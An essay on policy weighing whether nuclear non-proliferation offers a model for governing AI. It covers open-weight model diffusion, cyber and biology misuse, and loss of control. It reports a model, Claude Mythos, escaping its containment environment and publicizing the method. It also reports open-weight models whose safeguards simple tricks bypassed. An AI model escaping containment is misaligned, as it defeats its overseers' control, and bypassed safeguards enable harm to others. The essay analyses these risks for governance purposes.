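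Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Hatz describes two limits to the parallel: chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and somebody who downloads a model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it.

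Running a model also takes chips, though far fewer. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with one Chinese model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small group could afford many such attacks, but it could not run the millions of copies that a large data centre might. Copying therefore moves risk away from the leaders when a few copies are enough to do the harm. The risk of harm that needs enormous computing power stays mostly with the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

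### Harm without a large arsenal

The superpowers account for most of the expected harm from nuclear war because they have most of the warheads, and even in crowded South Asian cities it would take at least 15 bombs to kill 10 million people. A contagious pathogen, however, multiplies by itself, so the death toll depends on how easily it spreads and how often it kills, and hardly at all on how much the attacker made. Malicious software that copies itself between computers works similarly.

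If an AI model could supply the expertise a small group lacks, that group might threaten as many people as a nuclear-armed state does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the requests for help with cyberattacks or with biology that could serve either research or weapons.

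To cause an epidemic, an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as answers to such questions, and nobody has used AI to make a pathogen that killed large numbers of people. But if AI can remove the main obstacle, this difference matters more than any other for the comparison, because the main reason for ranking the superpowers first no longer holds. The leaders' models may be more capable in biology than GLM-5.2, but the companies that run them can block dangerous requests and watch for people who keep trying.

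### Harm that no government chose

A nuclear weapon can explode without a leader's order, but it does not then choose more targets. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might keep acting after the first failure and resist attempts to stop it. The threat of retaliation can't deter a government from an attack by an AI system that it never ordered and may be unable to stop.

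Klyman and Piliero suggest making each country responsible for a catastrophic AI system built on its territory, as the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. That would encourage governments to take care beforehand, but it would not help once a system was out of control.

This difference shifts risk towards the leaders, since the first system capable of escaping human control would probably be one of the most advanced. Claude Mythos provided an early, harmless example. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* reports that the model escaped the closed environment built to contain it, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so.

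Sudden progress makes such surprises more likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the restricted Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. A developer that expects steady progress may test a new model with methods suited to a weaker one. Followers will reach the same level later, when developers know more about what can go wrong, although a careless follower could ignore what the leader learned.

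### Companies instead of governments

Governments built all nine nuclear arsenals. But according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. So companies also make most of the decisions about who gets a dangerous AI capability, and their decisions differed greatly in 2026.

- Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a consortium of several dozen organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that it left out OpenAI, which was reportedly about six months behind with a comparable model.
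- Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then published them for anyone to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports.

Companies can also profit from spreading the AI models they build, while few governments have seen a similar advantage in giving away nuclear weapons. Three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because its computers could not meet the demand. It still planned to publish the model's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this would let the model spread on other people's computers and compete with American systems.

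It is harder to say who the leaders are in AI than in nuclear weapons, because private companies develop the models. The United States is home to the strongest closed models and also to Amazon, whose open-weight model is six months behind. The companies that do most to spread advanced capabilities are based in China, the other leading AI power. Much of the risk from open-weight models therefore comes from companies that are followers, but responsibility for it falls largely on China and partly on the United States, because their governments could forbid the releases, even when the harm happens elsewhere.

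### What outsiders can see

Earthquake sensors detect nuclear tests, and satellites show where a missile came from. Deterrence depends on such evidence, because a government can threaten retaliation only if it would know whom to hit. The origin of a cyberattack or an epidemic may remain uncertain for months or permanently.

Inspectors could find the large data centres that train leading models more easily than copies running on private machines. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker argues that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if they concentrate on hardware. That might work for the leading developers, but it would miss a criminal group with a downloaded model and a few rented computers. Less of the risk therefore comes from the leading developers, because others can watch and threaten them.

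Even the leading powers' progress in AI is only partly visible. Satellites can count missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what models have been trained there. A government that cannot tell how far a rival has got may assume the worst, which adds to the danger of war between the leading powers.

### Whether a head start helps defenders

A large nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a small one from attacking, but it cannot stop that country's missiles once they are launched. A strong AI model can help its owner prevent attacks by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. The consortium that received Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

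The defenders' advantage was short-lived. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from that contrast, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models.

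Even after developers find and repair a flaw, users also remain exposed until they receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave an AI model, GLM-5.3, repairs to the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each repair was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who fix flaws faster may therefore give attackers more clues to exploit, unless updates also reach users faster.

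It is still unclear how much harm wide access has done. Early in the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that even an accidental open release of Anthropic's Mythos would have caused "an acceleration" of cyberattacks rather than a new level of danger. A wave of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders searching for flaws also produce them, and an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several other steps before doing damage.

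Some people think wide access helps defenders more than it harms them. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that mostly served large firms. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, think it is no longer possible to confine these abilities to well-meaning users. If they are right, the practical question is how well everyone else prepares.

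Defence reduces the harm that followers can do, so leaders account for a larger share of the remaining risk. But defence works best for software, which a company can patch remotely. Against a new pathogen, somebody would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, and a six-month lead might not be enough.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

A few countries limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling materials that others can't easily get, much like an export cartel. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such material, because smugglers move advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. AI is also useful throughout the economy, so restricting it costs far more than restricting plutonium.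 The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position.

Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can distinguish civilian from military uses fairly clearly, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. There is no similarly clear distinction between safe and dangerous AI, since a system that designs medicines might also help design a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than which countries have it. Their example is the 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither country could stop the other from having hackers. AI Frontiers would rely on bodies that set technical standards, like those for aviation and telecommunications.

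The argument about materials is strong, and the short lags since 2025 have made it stronger. The claim that the bomb's value is all or nothing is weaker. It may be true of prestige and deterrence, but 60 warheads could do far less harm than 5,000. The article also concedes that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb.

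Critics also tend to undervalue delay. According to the article, export controls only buy time until competitors catch up, but nuclear controls also often only delayed determined states such as Pakistan. The 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that delay is valuable if people use the time well.

Hatz replies instead that we can learn from the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. It is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from others. The United States and China have no such shared view of AI, so the comparison shows anyone who wants an AI treaty what is missing.

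This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the four-step argument about the leading powers depends on nuclear weapons and AI really being alike, and they may differ in how much a large arsenal matters.

### A capability that spreads after six months

Suppose leading developers create a dangerous new capability and keep it to themselves for six months, after which an open-weight model makes it available to everyone. The first five years then consist of one half-year in which only the leaders have the capability and nine in which access is wide. All the probabilities below are invented.

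| When harm is most likely | Risk of catastrophe in the first half-year | Risk in each later half-year | Total over five years | Share from the first half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first creation | 1% | 0.02% | 1.18% | 85% |
| With wide access | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.92% | 2% |

The top row describes a system that might escape control before its makers understand it. If it doesn't escape, they learn how to handle it and the later risk is small. The bottom row describes a tool for making pathogens or attacking infrastructure, which is fairly safe while only a few supervised users have it and dangerous once anyone can get it. The leaders are six months ahead in both cases, and the total risk is similar, but the share of it that comes while only the leaders have the capability is 85 per cent in the top row and 2 per cent in the bottom row. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely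 would put about half the risk in those first six months.

The two cases also call for different precautions. In the bottom row, doubling the lead to a year would lower the total by only 9 per cent, but the total would fall by almost half if defenders used the original six months to halve the later risk. Neither step would do much in the top row, where most of the danger comes before anyone else has the capability. To reduce that danger, the leaders would have to test more carefully before creating the system, or decide not to create it.

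Hacking roughly followed this timetable in 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, although Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, show GLM-5.3 still slightly behind Mythos Preview, with a score of 160 to 165. No catastrophe occurred in either period, so this case does not show which row is closer to the truth. Hacking may also be a poor guide to biology or loss of control.

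The scenario also assumes that followers copy a tested system. Z.ai and Moonshot train their own models, so they may run the risks of creation again. If three followers each did so at half the leaders' risk, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the top row, and the leaders' share would fall from 85 to 37 per cent. Followers could avoid much of that risk if the leaders told them what had gone wrong, but competing companies have reasons to keep that information to themselves.
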